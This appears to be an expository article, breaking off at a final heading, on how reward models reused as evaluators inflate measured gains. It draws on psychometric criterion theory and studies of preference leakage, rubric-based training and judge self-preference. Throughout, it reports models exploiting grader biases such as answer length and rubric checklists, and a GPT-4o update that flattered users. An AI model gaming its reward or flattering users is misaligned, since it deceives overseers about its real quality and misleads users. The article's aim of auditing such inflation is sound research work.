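# Criterion contamination when reward models double as evaluation metrics

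## What a contaminated criterion is, and how a reward model becomes one

Criterion contamination occurs when a measure of success partly reflects something other than success. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where it described employee ratings that depended partly on the hiring test they were being used to evaluate. AI developers create the same problem when they train a system to score well with an automatic grader and then use that grader, or one with similar flaws, to measure how much the system has improved.

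Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to raise the grade, out of 100, that a second language model gives its answers. Before training, the answers averaged 60. Afterwards, the same grader gives them an average of 75 on questions not used in training. The chatbot may really be 15 points better. Or it may be only 5 points better, with the other 10 points coming from much longer answers, because the grader gives extra marks for length and training pushed the answers that way. The developer can't tell which from the grader's scores, since they would be the same in both cases.

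Something close to this happened with AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares chatbots' answers. In April 2024, the developers of a training method called Direct Nash Optimization reported that a model with 7 billion parameters, small for the time, had beaten GPT-4 on the benchmark. Lambert writes in *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback that the result did not hold up in real use, and that gaming the benchmark through answer length became bad enough for AlpacaEval to add a correction for it.

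### Reward models and evaluators

A reward model is any automatic scorer whose scores developers use to train a system or to select its outputs. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers usually build the scorer from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A language model then learns to attach a number *r* to each answer, such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B comes out as close as possible to

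1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores predict that people will prefer each answer half the time, and a 2-point lead for A predicts that they will prefer A about 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero. Other reward models work without this step. One example is a general-purpose language model that grades answers against a written rubric. An automatic metric of translation quality also becomes a reward model when someone trains a translation system to score higher on it.

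Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the system writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour moves away from where it began. This is the KL penalty, named after a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and Lambert calls it the main safeguard in practice against optimising too far. Best-of-N leaves the parameters unchanged. The system generates N answers to a prompt, say 16, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Both methods turn a baseline system into an optimised system by favouring whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not it deserves a high score.

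An evaluator is the instrument whose scores developers report as evidence of how good a system is. It may be a panel of people, a benchmark with an answer key, or another language model. It should measure true quality, though no instrument does so perfectly. Whether a scoring model is a reward model or an evaluator depends entirely on how people use its scores, not on how it is built. The two roles overlap easily because a developer who has just built the best available scorer of helpfulness has an obvious reason both to train on its scores and to report them.

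### The criterion problem in psychology

Personnel psychologists faced this problem a century ago. To find out whether a hiring test works, an employer needs a measure of how well people do the job, called the criterion. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) recounts that in 1949 Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for what the employer cares about, the complete final goal of the selection or training. Because the ultimate criterion is an abstraction, the employer has to use an actual criterion, such as a supervisor's rating, whose value depends on how close it comes to the ultimate one.

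*Evaluating Criterion*, Brown's chapter in an open textbook, uses the job of an administrative assistant as an example. The actual criterion covers typing speed, punctuality, computer skills and dealings with clients, which are all part of the job. It omits written communication and creativity, which are also part of the job, and this omission is called criterion deficiency. Criterion contamination occurs because the assistant's attractiveness and how much the supervisor likes them also affect the actual criterion. Relevance is the share of the variation in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. For an AI system, the ultimate criterion is true quality and the actual criterion is the evaluator's score. An evaluator that never checks facts is deficient, and one that adds marks for length is contaminated.

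*Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching document from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes the classic case of contamination. A supervisor learns that a worker got a top score on a test of critical reasoning, and then rates that worker's decisions on the job. Knowing the score may affect the rating as much as the worker's ability does. The employer sees that the rating agrees with the test and concludes that the test predicts performance, when part of the agreement comes from the supervisor's knowledge of the score.

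The precaution against criterion contamination predates the term. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in the *Criteria of Vocational Success* part of their manual of employment psychology, told investigators to collect ratings from people who did not know the tests, because a rater who knew them would be likely to judge success in the tests instead of success in the work. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, trace the term to Bellows in 1941. In their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, US agencies told employers to keep test scores out of any judgement of workers that would serve as a criterion.

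Brogden and Taylor (1950) treated criterion bias systematically in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*. Johnson (1978), in *An Exploratory Study of Bias in the Nominations of Best and Worst Worker*, restates their definition of bias as anything other than measurement error and sampling error that moves criterion scores away from the "true" criterion. Besides deficiency and contamination, their classification includes unequal units along the scale and wrong weights when several elements make up one score. Brown's textbook uses "contamination" more loosely, to include random error. The narrower usage is more helpful for AI evaluation, because random error averages out over a few thousand prompts and bias does not. Brogden and Taylor also held that no wholly satisfactory empirical test of a criterion exists, so its users have to defend it by argument, as they do when defining "helpful".

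Brogden and Taylor's most useful distinction is between bias that correlates with the test and bias that doesn't, which they called "test-free". Test-free bias behaves much like extra measurement error. Bias that correlates with the test does real harm, because it can make a test look valid when the test has little or no power to predict the true criterion. The National Research Council makes the same distinction and extends it to deficiency, which matters most when the criterion omits a part of the job that is related to what the test measures.

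In AI evaluation, the reward model corresponds to the hiring test and the evaluator to the supervisor. If the evaluator scores every answer 5 points too high, the comparison between the baseline and optimised systems is unaffected, because both scores rise by the same amount. If the evaluator and the reward model both overrate long answers, the comparison is badly distorted, because training lengthens the answers and the evaluator scores the added length as improvement. The part of two instruments' errors that moves together is called shared error. When one model fills both roles, all of its systematic error is shared. Two different models can also share much of their systematic error through common lineage, meaning descent from the same base model, model family or training data.

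The parallel with hiring has limits. In personnel work, contamination inflates a correlation across people, which makes a test look better than it is. Here it inflates the difference between two average scores, so a round of training looks more effective than it was. The shared error also tends to grow during training, because optimisation keeps moving the system towards outputs that the reward model overrates, whereas a supervisor who has seen the test scores contaminates the ratings once.

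Contamination and deficiency often occur together. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot agree with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the main ones during training. Benchmark results were good, and users in comparison trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but the release evaluations were plainly deficient because none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The comparison trials were probably contaminated as well, since people who click thumbs-up on a flattering answer are likely to pick it in a trial for the same reason.

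A contaminated criterion can also reverse a ranking. The psychometrician Lee Cronbach, quoted by the National Research Council, warned about criteria that raise the apparent validity of one predictor while lowering that of another. The same problem can arise in AI when a system trained towards the evaluator's preferences is compared with one trained towards something else. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, faced this kind of choice among versions of their model. According to Lambert, they released a version that scored higher in mathematics, code and reasoning over versions that did best on chat benchmarks graded by language models.

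### The Mirror study

There is evidence from clinical psychology that overlap alone can inflate a result. Several recent studies reported that language models could predict people's depression scores very accurately. In some of them, the model read a patient's answers to a depression assessment and predicted the score on that same assessment. Li and colleagues call this a Mirror evaluation and set out to measure the overlap's effect while holding everything else fixed.

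The researchers recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice in one session. The life-history interview resembled a first appointment at a clinic, with broad questions about education, relationships, sleep, health and coping. The structured interview asked ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of major depression in the past two weeks, and the number of symptoms present was the criterion. The researchers then prompted three language models, without training them, to estimate that number. The models read the transcript of the structured interview in the Mirror condition and the transcript of the life-history interview in the Non-Mirror condition. Each participant had also filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms. It serves here as an audit instrument, the term later sections use for a second measure of true quality that is kept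 separate from the suspected overlap.

The table gives the correlation (Pearson's *r*, where 1 is perfect agreement) between the models' estimates and each measure.

| Model | Interview score, Mirror | Interview score, Non-Mirror | PHQ-9, Mirror | PHQ-9, Non-Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .90 | .57 | .53 | .55 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .56 | .54 | .49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | .88 | .63 | .50 | .51 |

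The Mirror condition looks far superior when compared against the interview score, but the advantage disappears against the questionnaire, where the best correlation in either condition is about .54. The questionnaire results (the right half of the table) give almost no support for the idea that a model needs the structured interview to assess depression well, though a reader who saw only the interview results (the left half) would conclude that it does.

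Not all of the gap between .90 and .57 is spurious, because a direct question about appetite gives a model real information that a conversation about university life may not. One participant described healthy eating in the life history and then reported a change of appetite in the structured interview, which no reader of the life history could have known. When the researchers correlated ranks instead of raw scores, the Mirror condition kept a small advantage on the PHQ-9 (.58 to .62, against .47 to .55). The interview score itself correlated only .58 with the questionnaire, so estimates that nearly copied the interview score had little room to do better. The exact figures are also imprecise, because the sample was 110 participants from one campus. Still, the life-history estimates agreed much less with the interview than the Mirror estimates did, yet tracked the questionnaire about as well.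 This is hard to explain unless much of the Mirror advantage was specific to the interview.

Li and colleagues conclude that a Mirror evaluation tests reliability, not validity. The model acts as a second scorer of the same interview, so a correlation of .90 means that the two scorers agree. A similar problem arises when a reward model grades the system trained on it. A rise in its score is good evidence that the training optimised that score, but much weaker evidence that true quality improved. The study covers only part of the problem, though, because nobody in it trained a model to raise the criterion score. The experiments with language models address how large the inflation becomes when someone does.

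### Leakage, overfitting and over-optimisation

Three other faults produce impressive scores and disappointing systems, and people often use the word "contamination" for the wrong one.

In machine learning, "contamination" most often means that test questions or their answers have leaked into the training data. Psychologists treat this as a matter of test security. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, distinguishes it from what she calls reactivity, the change in people's behaviour when they know that someone is assessing them. Supervisors may rate honestly for a research project and then start gaming the same form once it decides pay. She cites a finding that scores collected for research were sometimes uncorrelated with scores on the same measure collected for appraisal. New questions fix a leak, but they don't fix a grader that overrates long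 answers, because it will overrate long answers to the new questions too.

A system overfits when what it learned from its training prompts does not carry over to new ones, so it scores worse on them. Both scores measure the same task, as Lambert points out, so testing on held-out prompts exposes the problem. The eCFR text of the 1978 hiring guidelines addresses the equivalent danger in a separate clause, which warns against validity figures inflated by chance and names large samples and cross-validation (checking a result on fresh data) as safeguards. Neither safeguard helps against contamination. The chatbot in the opening example scored 75 on questions it had never seen, and a million more such questions would only have given a more precise estimate of the inflated average.

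Over-optimisation is the hardest problem to keep separate from contamination, because both have the same source. It happens when a system's reward-model score keeps rising while its true quality levels off and then declines. Lambert describes the standard experiment, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2023. Asking people to judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, to stand in for true quality. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against only those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

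Contamination distorts the measurement before over-optimisation, in this sense, harms the system. While the gold score is flattening, it is still rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. Suppose that early in training the evaluator shows a gain of 10 points and an audit instrument on the same scale shows 7. The inflation share, the fraction of the evaluator's gain that the audit does not confirm, is then 30%. Later the evaluator shows a gain of 20 points and the audit shows 4, so the share is 80%. Quality is already below its peak, although the system still beats the baseline. Later still the evaluator shows a gain of 25 and the audit shows a loss of 3, so the share exceeds 100%. At the first of these points the system has improved but the evaluator overstates the gain, so the developer should keep the system and correct the number. By the last, the developer should go back to an earlier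 version, but the evaluator's score does not reveal this because it has risen throughout.

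## Tracing where the training signal and the evaluator overlap

To find out how much of a gain is real, a developer first lists every point at which a score influenced the system. Reinforcement learning is the obvious one, but developers also use scores to select training examples, to choose which version of a model to release, and sometimes to pick the answer a user sees. For each use, the developer then checks what the scorer and the evaluator share, which may be a model, a prompt, a rubric, training data or an earlier model from which both were derived.

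A single model can play more roles in a project than the project's summary suggests. *ActReview* (2026) describes a system that drafts peer reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 rewrote the training examples, helped construct the rubrics, scored answers during reinforcement learning and then compared the finished system with its rivals. The paper discloses this in an appendix, but in many projects a reader has to piece it together from the data, training and evaluation sections.

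### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give a formal definition of the problem, which they call metric interference. They work on machine translation, but the definition carries over to other tasks. Normally, a metric M computes a score from an input x, the system's output h(x) and a reference answer r:

score = M(x, h(x), r)

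Interference occurs when a metric has already influenced the output:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Here M′ is the metric that influenced the system. It may be M itself, or a different metric that correlates with M for reasons other than quality. The second possibility matters because the usual remedy, optimising one metric and reporting another, assumes that the two agree only because both track quality. Pombal and colleagues doubt this for translation metrics, most of which have similar architectures and were trained on similar data.

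Interference is direct when a metric chooses among finished outputs at test time. It is indirect when the metric changes the system's parameters, θ, either through the choice of training data or through the training itself:

score = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r)

Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more than indirect interference, and in their translation experiments, selecting outputs did distort scores more than filtering data. They did not test reinforcement learning, which is also indirect but usually optimizes a score much more strongly than filtering does. It therefore makes sense to search a project for the most direct overlaps first, but directness is only a rough guide to how bad each overlap is.

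### Where scores enter a project

**Selecting outputs at test time.** If the same reward model selects the best-of-N outputs and evaluates them, the reported average includes only the outputs it scored highest on each test prompt. This overlap is easy to miss because selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so the training records may not show it. An auditor can look for it in the settings used to produce the evaluated outputs. The developer can easily remove the overlap by evaluating one unselected output per prompt, but that measures a different product if users normally get the selected one.

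**Reinforcement learning.** It helps to record the scoring model and its rubric separately, because a study can change one and keep the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, with a model called Doubao-mini grading its answers against checklists. An unrelated model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then evaluated the answers. The scores it gave rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of checklist used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The outside judge (a language model that grades outputs, whether for training or evaluation) therefore recorded a gain when it used a similar checklist. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges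 without it preferred the model from before training.

The scoring model also needs to be checked for whether it comes from the same model family as a reward model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the researchers trained some systems with Qwen2.5-3B as the reward model and others with GPT-OSS-20B. They evaluated all of them with GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as an external grader. GPT-OSS-120B was not used in training, but it is from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so any error the two models share would favour the systems trained with GPT-OSS-20B.

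The training signal and the evaluator can also overlap through the labels used to train the reward model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a reward model by adding a small classifier to Qwen3-1.7B and training only that classifier, on labels from GPT-4o. A reader couldn't tell from the name "Qwen3-1.7B" that the reward model is connected to GPT-4o, but it would share errors with a GPT-4o-based evaluator to the extent that the classifier learned them from the labels.

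Whoever chose the better answer in each preference pair acted as a scorer, whether the developer used the pairs to build a reward model or to train the system directly. If a language model chose, the list should include its name and version. The list should also include the name and version of any language model that wrote example answers for the system to imitate. Although that model gave no scores, the system learned its habits, and a related evaluator may reward them.

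**Filtering training data.** A developer may score a large pool of examples and keep only the highest-scoring ones. In one experiment, Pombal and colleagues used translation metrics to pick 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Filtering can only select from existing examples, so it usually has a weaker influence than reinforcement learning. But it is harder to trace, because someone else may have filtered a public dataset before the developer downloaded it.

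**Choosing a checkpoint or prompt.** A training run produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and developers often release the one with the highest validation score. They choose system prompts and training settings in the same way. This is best-of-N applied to whole systems, and with a dozen candidates it exerts little optimization pressure. But the reward model may still favor the wrong checkpoint. In all four of the main training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward model's own score peaked at or very near the last checkpoint. In the two runs with a weak reward model, the score from a panel of three outside judges had peaked around the middle, so choosing by the reward model would have selected a checkpoint from after the real improvement had stopped.

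### Preference leakage

A search like this turns up many weak connections between the training signal and the evaluator, and a developer needs to know which ones matter. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, although its main experiment involves no reward model. One language model, the data generator, writes example answers. A smaller student model learns to imitate them, and a judge then compares the student's answers with another model's. Preference leakage occurs when the judge overrates the student because the judge and the data generator are related. Formally, a related judge gives the student a higher expected score than an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality.

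The study distinguishes three kinds of relatedness:

- The judge and the data generator are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or because it learned from the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same model family, such as different versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started these student models from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, to limit the influence of other models. All three large models then judged the students in pairs on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

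Write W(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score for two models is

½ × [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ],

where A(i) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student i. Each half of the formula shows how far a judge's verdict on its own student lies above the average of the two judges' verdicts.

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o as judge gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above the average for that student. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about evenly matched, as they are here, the score is close to the difference in percentage points between the win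 rates the two judges gave the same student (55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3).

The table gives the scores averaged over the two benchmarks, with each model judging the student that it had taught.

| Pair of models | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen 2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for both pairs that include Gemini and near zero for the third, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. A score near zero doesn't show that the judges are unbiased, because the measure compares them with each other and not with the truth. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 may both judge their students fairly, or their preferences may be so similar that each overrates the other's student as much as its own. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, their verdicts suggested that Gemini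 was the most biased judge and LLaMA the least.

The researchers then varied the relation between judge and data generator, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with new instructions | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, with the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
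| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance condition, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote a new set of answers, and a second student was trained on those. The bias remained almost as strong after this extra step. In the same-series condition, the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the data generators. In the different-series condition, they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those older judges are also weaker, which may explain part of the drop, and all five figures come from one pair of generators. Still, inheritance produced more than twice as much leakage as membership of the same series. A developer who checks only which company made each model will therefore miss some of the most closely related models, because one company's model can be trained on the outputs of another's.

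The score also depended heavily on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student imitated complete answers, 5.2% when it learned from GPT-4o and Gemini's labels of the better of two answers, and −2.7% when it only saw four example answers in its prompt. Learning from labels is the closest of the three to training against a judge's scores, but the low 5.2% offers limited reassurance. Learning once from a fixed set of labels applies much weaker training pressure than a long reinforcement learning run, in which the system keeps producing new answers and the reward model keeps grading them. Leakage also rose with the share of generated data in the training mix. The researchers varied that share from 10% upwards and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

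Asking a judge to identify its own students' answers doesn't help trace the overlap. When Li, Sun and colleagues tried this, the judges did about as well as random guessing. However, a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers do carry marks of their origin. Some of those marks are stylistic. In a later experiment, a rewriting model removed each answer's style while keeping its meaning, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

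The models in the study are now old, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers, including their own, to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of inheritance among models that handle both images and text. LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, which reuse parts of its training pipeline.

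DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, looked for leakage and did not find it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote examples of feedback for dental hygiene students, and two small models learned from 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. If leakage grew with exposure, the judge Claude Sonnet 5.5 should have become more generous relative to the judge GPT-6.1 Sol as the training sets grew. None of the seven metrics showed this for both small models. However, the test would have missed a bias that was already complete at 1,000 examples, because Claude wrote all the training data. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an imperfect baseline, since it disagreed with the other judges on several metrics.

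### New prompts, same judge

A judge's biases carry over to new prompts, so testing on new prompts doesn't resolve worries about overlap, though developers often cite it as a defense. In the preference-leakage study, the student models were trained on one collection of prompts and judged on two others, and the bias still appeared. Rewording the judge's instructions didn't remove it either. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the rewording changed the preference-leakage score from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval and from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard.

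Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem more openly than most in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They used GPT-OSS-120B to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions with rubrics, and set aside 15% of the questions for validation and 15% for the final test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-20B grading each answer against the rubric and the source document. The average grade on the test questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%.

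GPT-OSS-20B also gave those final grades, so the same model supplied the reward, tracked progress on held-out questions, guided the choice of checkpoint and produced the headline result. The researchers took sensible precautions, such as making the judge's grades less random and giving no credit when its output was malformed. These reduce noise but don't correct a consistent preference in the judge. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out result can't rule out that the system learned to exploit this particular judge. They had no comparison with human graders or a second judge.

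Accuracy also rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points on four outside benchmarks with answer keys. The gains were about 1 and 3 points on two mathematics tests and between 8 and 9 points on two versions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This is good evidence that the training taught the model something, but it doesn't show how much of the 45.6-point gain in the judge's grades is real, because the benchmarks measure other abilities on other scales. Some of the improvement on GPQA could also come from answering in the expected format, since the untrained model scored about 25% on its four-option questions, no better than guessing.

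Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the reward model, then had both GPT-4o-mini and an outside panel of three judges score it on 300 held-out prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three judges rejected 39% of the rubric points that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger reward model, the two sets of scores stayed close throughout.

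An overlap is therefore a reason to check a gain, but it doesn't prove that the gain is inflated. *ActReview* used GPT-5.4 at every stage, including evaluation. On 200 test cases, GPT-5.4 gave the trained system an overall win rate of 73.6% against one rival at diagnosing weaknesses in papers. Claude, which had no part in the project, gave it 72.9%, and human reviewers 72.8%. In *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write step-by-step instructions, gains were 10 to 13 points under the project's own judge and 7 to 11 points under two outside judges. *Autorubric* (2026) used one Gemini model for both reward and evaluation, and its gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 under a GPT judge. That comparison used freshly generated answers to only 81 prompts, so chance may account for some of the difference.

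### An example of an overlap table

Suppose a company trains an open model to answer customers' questions about home insurance, and reports that training raised the average grade from 58 to 74 out of 100. The evaluator, a commercial language model called Judge A, grades answers to 600 new questions against the company's rubric. The company's records show the following.

| Use of a score or a model's output | What it shares with the evaluator | How serious it is |
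|---|---|---|
| A small reward model picks the best of 8 drafts for each customer | It learned from 50,000 of Judge A's grades | High: it selects the very answers that Judge A grades |
| Judge A supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, with a reworded prompt | Model and rubric | High: thousands of updates push towards its errors |
| Judge A's predecessor wrote 20,000 example answers for the assistant to imitate | Model family, and perhaps training data | Moderate: higher if Judge A learned from its predecessor's outputs |
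| A quality classifier removed half of the old customer chats | Nothing known: it learned from human ratings | Low |
| Judge A chose the best of 12 checkpoints on separate questions | Model and rubric | Moderate: few candidates, but it may favour a late one |
| Staff chose between five system prompts without seeing any grades | Nothing | None |
| The open model's maker trained it on data from undisclosed sources | Unknown | Low for the gain |

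The ratings depend on how much the scorer shares with the evaluator and on how strongly the project optimised for the scorer's output. Judge A appears in both the reinforcement learning and checkpoint rows, but reinforcement learning involves far more optimisation than a single choice among 12 candidates. The last row gets a low rating because, if the open model wrote in a style that Judge A overrates, it did so before the company's training began. That would raise both the 58 and the 74 and mostly cancel out of the difference, but it would matter a great deal in a comparison with a competitor's assistant.

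The table also shows that switching to an unrelated Judge B would break the link through the model in the reinforcement learning and checkpoint rows, and would weaken the links through the drafts and the example answers. The link through the rubric would remain, however, if the company kept the same rubric. Suppose the rubric gives a point for mentioning the customer's excess but none for warning that the deadline for a claim is about to pass. The assistant has learned to mention the excess in every answer, and Judge B would give it the point just as Judge A did. Judge B's scores would not reveal that the warnings had disappeared.

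## How shared error becomes measured gain

An overlap table shows where a gain might be inflated, but not by how much. A small statistical model gives a first estimate of the inflation. The model is too simple to describe a real training run, but it shows which quantities a developer would have to measure.

Take a large number of answers that the baseline system could give to one prompt. Each has a true quality, T, which the reward model and the evaluator both measure with some error:

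R = T + E_R

M = T + E_M

R is the reward model's score, M is the evaluator's score, and E_R and E_M are their respective errors. We assume all variables are normally distributed and the errors are independent of T, though they may be related to each other. Their covariance, c, measures the shared error and is the average product of their deviations from their means.

Now keep only answers that the reward model scores highly, so that the average of R rises by an amount dR. With normal distributions, the average of any other quantity rises by dR times its covariance with R, divided by the variance of R. The covariance of T with R is just Var(T), because the error adds nothing to it. The covariance of M with R is Var(T) + c. Therefore:

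rise in T = dR × Var(T) / Var(R)

rise in M = dR × (Var(T) + c) / Var(R)

unreal share of M's gain = c / (Var(T) + c)

The last line is the share of the gain that a perfect audit instrument would measure as inflation. It doesn't contain dR, so in this model heavier optimisation increases the real and unreal parts of the gain by the same proportion.

Suppose Var(T) is 1, each error has a variance of 0.5, and c is 0.3, so Var(R) is 1.5. If selection raises the average of R by 1.5, true quality rises by 1.0 and the evaluator's average score rises by 1.3, so 23% of the measured gain is inflation. Reporting the reward model's own scores would give a gain of 1.5, of which 33% is inflation, because all of the reward model's error would then count toward the gain. Using a different evaluator removes 0.2 of the 0.5 points of inflation.

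Educational testing has used the same arithmetic for decades. *Classical Test Theory* (Verhelst, 2004) defines the reliability of test scores as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Kelley's formula uses reliability to estimate a person's true score. If the average is 100 and the reliability is 0.88, people who score 112 have true scores that average 110.56, so 12% of their 12-point lead over the average is error. The reward model in the example has a reliability of 1/1.5, or two thirds, so a third of its gain is error.

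Having a judge grade the same answers twice would be the wrong way to estimate that reliability, though, because a judge that gives every long answer 5 undeserved points would do so both times and look perfectly reliable. Classical test theory would count those points as part of the true score, which is only the average a person would get over many sittings of the same test. Verhelst warns against reading it as the score the person deserves.

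The model describes selection, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. If training reached its optimum, the probability of each answer would be its baseline probability multiplied by e^(R/β) and rescaled, where β is the strength of the penalty. The formulas for the resulting shift in the averages are exact when the distributions are normal, but for other distributions they are approximate and hold only while the optimisation is light.

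The covariances should come from different answers to the same prompt, since training selects among those answers. If answers to many prompts are pooled, differences in prompt difficulty can make two instruments' scores correlate even when the instruments rank the answers to each prompt differently.

### Why agreement between two instruments isn't enough

In the worked example, R and M have a correlation of 0.87 on the baseline system's answers. This doesn't show that both measure quality, because the data on R and M contain only their two variances (1.5 each) and their covariance (1.3), and very different situations produce those same three numbers. In every row of this table, R rises by 1.5 and M by 1.3.

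| Var(T) | Variance of each error | Shared error, c | Rise in true quality | Unreal share of M's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 77% |

Collecting more scores from R and M would estimate the three numbers more precisely without telling the rows apart. A third measure can. Let H = T + E_H, where H's errors are independent of true quality and of the reward model's errors. The covariance of R and H is then Var(T) alone, and subtraction gives the shared error:

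c = Cov(R, M) − Cov(R, H)

The share of the measured gain that isn't real is 1 − Cov(R, H)/Cov(R, M). For the three rows, Cov(R, H) would be 1.3, 1.0 and 0.3. A developer can calculate this share before any training by having people grade a sample of the baseline system's answers.

Even a lot of noise in H makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. H can also share errors with the evaluator, since only its covariance with R enters the formula. But errors shared with the reward model do bias the estimate. If H and R have a shared error of 0.1, Cov(R, H) is 1.1 instead of 1.0, the estimate of c falls to 0.2, and the apparent unreal share is 15% instead of 23%. An audit instrument derived from the reward model will therefore tend to underestimate inflation.

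Psychologists have a more general version of this argument. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of the trait it should measure and the method it uses. Two tests may correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To separate the two explanations, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix.

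One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The correlation was much higher between two traits measured the same way than between two measures of the same trait. The word-association test's very low reliability, .28, explains part of the gap, but the standard correction for unreliability raises the .13 only to about .27.

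The same comparison works for a language-model judge that gives separate grades for accuracy and tone. Suppose the two grades correlate .70, while the judge's accuracy grades correlate only .30 with experts' accuracy grades. Much of the judge's accuracy grade then reflects something other than accuracy, unless accuracy and tone really are that closely correlated or the experts' grades are very unreliable.

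The model with R, M and H is a fragment of such a matrix, with one trait and three methods. It assumes that H's errors are independent of R's, which the three sets of scores can't confirm. Adding a trait gives a partial check. If the reward model's tone grades correlate with the experts' accuracy grades, and there is no reason for tone and accuracy to go together, the two methods probably share a source of error. A correlation of zero doesn't prove that the methods are independent, because a negative relation between the traits can cancel a positive relation between the methods. Campbell and Fiske regarded independence as a matter of degree, and thought the most a researcher could hope for in practice was evidence that two measures agree on a trait beyond what their methods have in common.

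### When the evaluator contains the reward

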